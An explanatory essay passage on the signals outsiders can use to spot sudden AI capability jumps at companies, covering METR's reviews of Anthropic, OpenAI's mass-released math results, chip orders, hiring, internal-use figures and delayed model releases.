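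Outsiders still cannot examine most of the evidence that METR found most informative in reaching its conclusion, because Anthropic redacted it, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A company may also recognize too late that its models have crossed its own early-warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's threshold.

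Secrecy can make gradual progress look abrupt. In October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open mathematical problems in one day, after giving a model about 4,000 to try. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 were full solutions. OpenAI's staff could have watched the number of results grow, but everyone else saw them all at once.

### Signs that a company is preparing something

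Since outsiders often can't test the newest models, they have to watch what companies do. The most visible step is ordering chips and data centres. A company needs these for a much larger training run, but also to serve more customers with existing models, just as troops may mass for an attack or for an exercise. Orders are also a poor guide to when a jump will come. If gw is right about OpenAI, someone who expected its growing supply of chips to bring better pretraining would have been about two years early. A company giving up revenue by moving chips from paying customers to one training run would be stronger evidence.

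Hiring shows what a company wants to achieve, but not whether it will succeed or get there first, as Google DeepMind learned with the Navier–Stokes problem. Hiring may also become harder to interpret, because a company whose AI does more of the research might hire fewer researchers just as its progress speeds up. A fall in job advertisements could then indicate either a setback or a breakthrough.

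Internal use is probably better evidence, because a company's own engineers will stop relying on a tool that wastes their time. It can also correct an exaggerated impression from tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared figures on real work inside OpenAI and Google with horizons projected from capability scores. At an 80% success rate, the projections were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times longer than Google's. Test scores can be a poor guide to how AI handles messy work, just as equipment counts misled analysts about how well Russia's army would fight in Ukraine. But internal figures are also biased, because employees choose which tasks to hand over. If they give a better model harder tasks, its success rate may not rise.

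Delayed releases are the most ambiguous sign. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for nine months because it feared misuse, and in 2025 Meta reportedly postponed its Behemoth model because the improvement was disappointing. In both cases, outsiders saw a company announce a model that the public could not use. How the company uses the model in the meantime is more revealing. It may already be using a strong model to do its own research, whereas it would probably leave a weak one unused or train it further.
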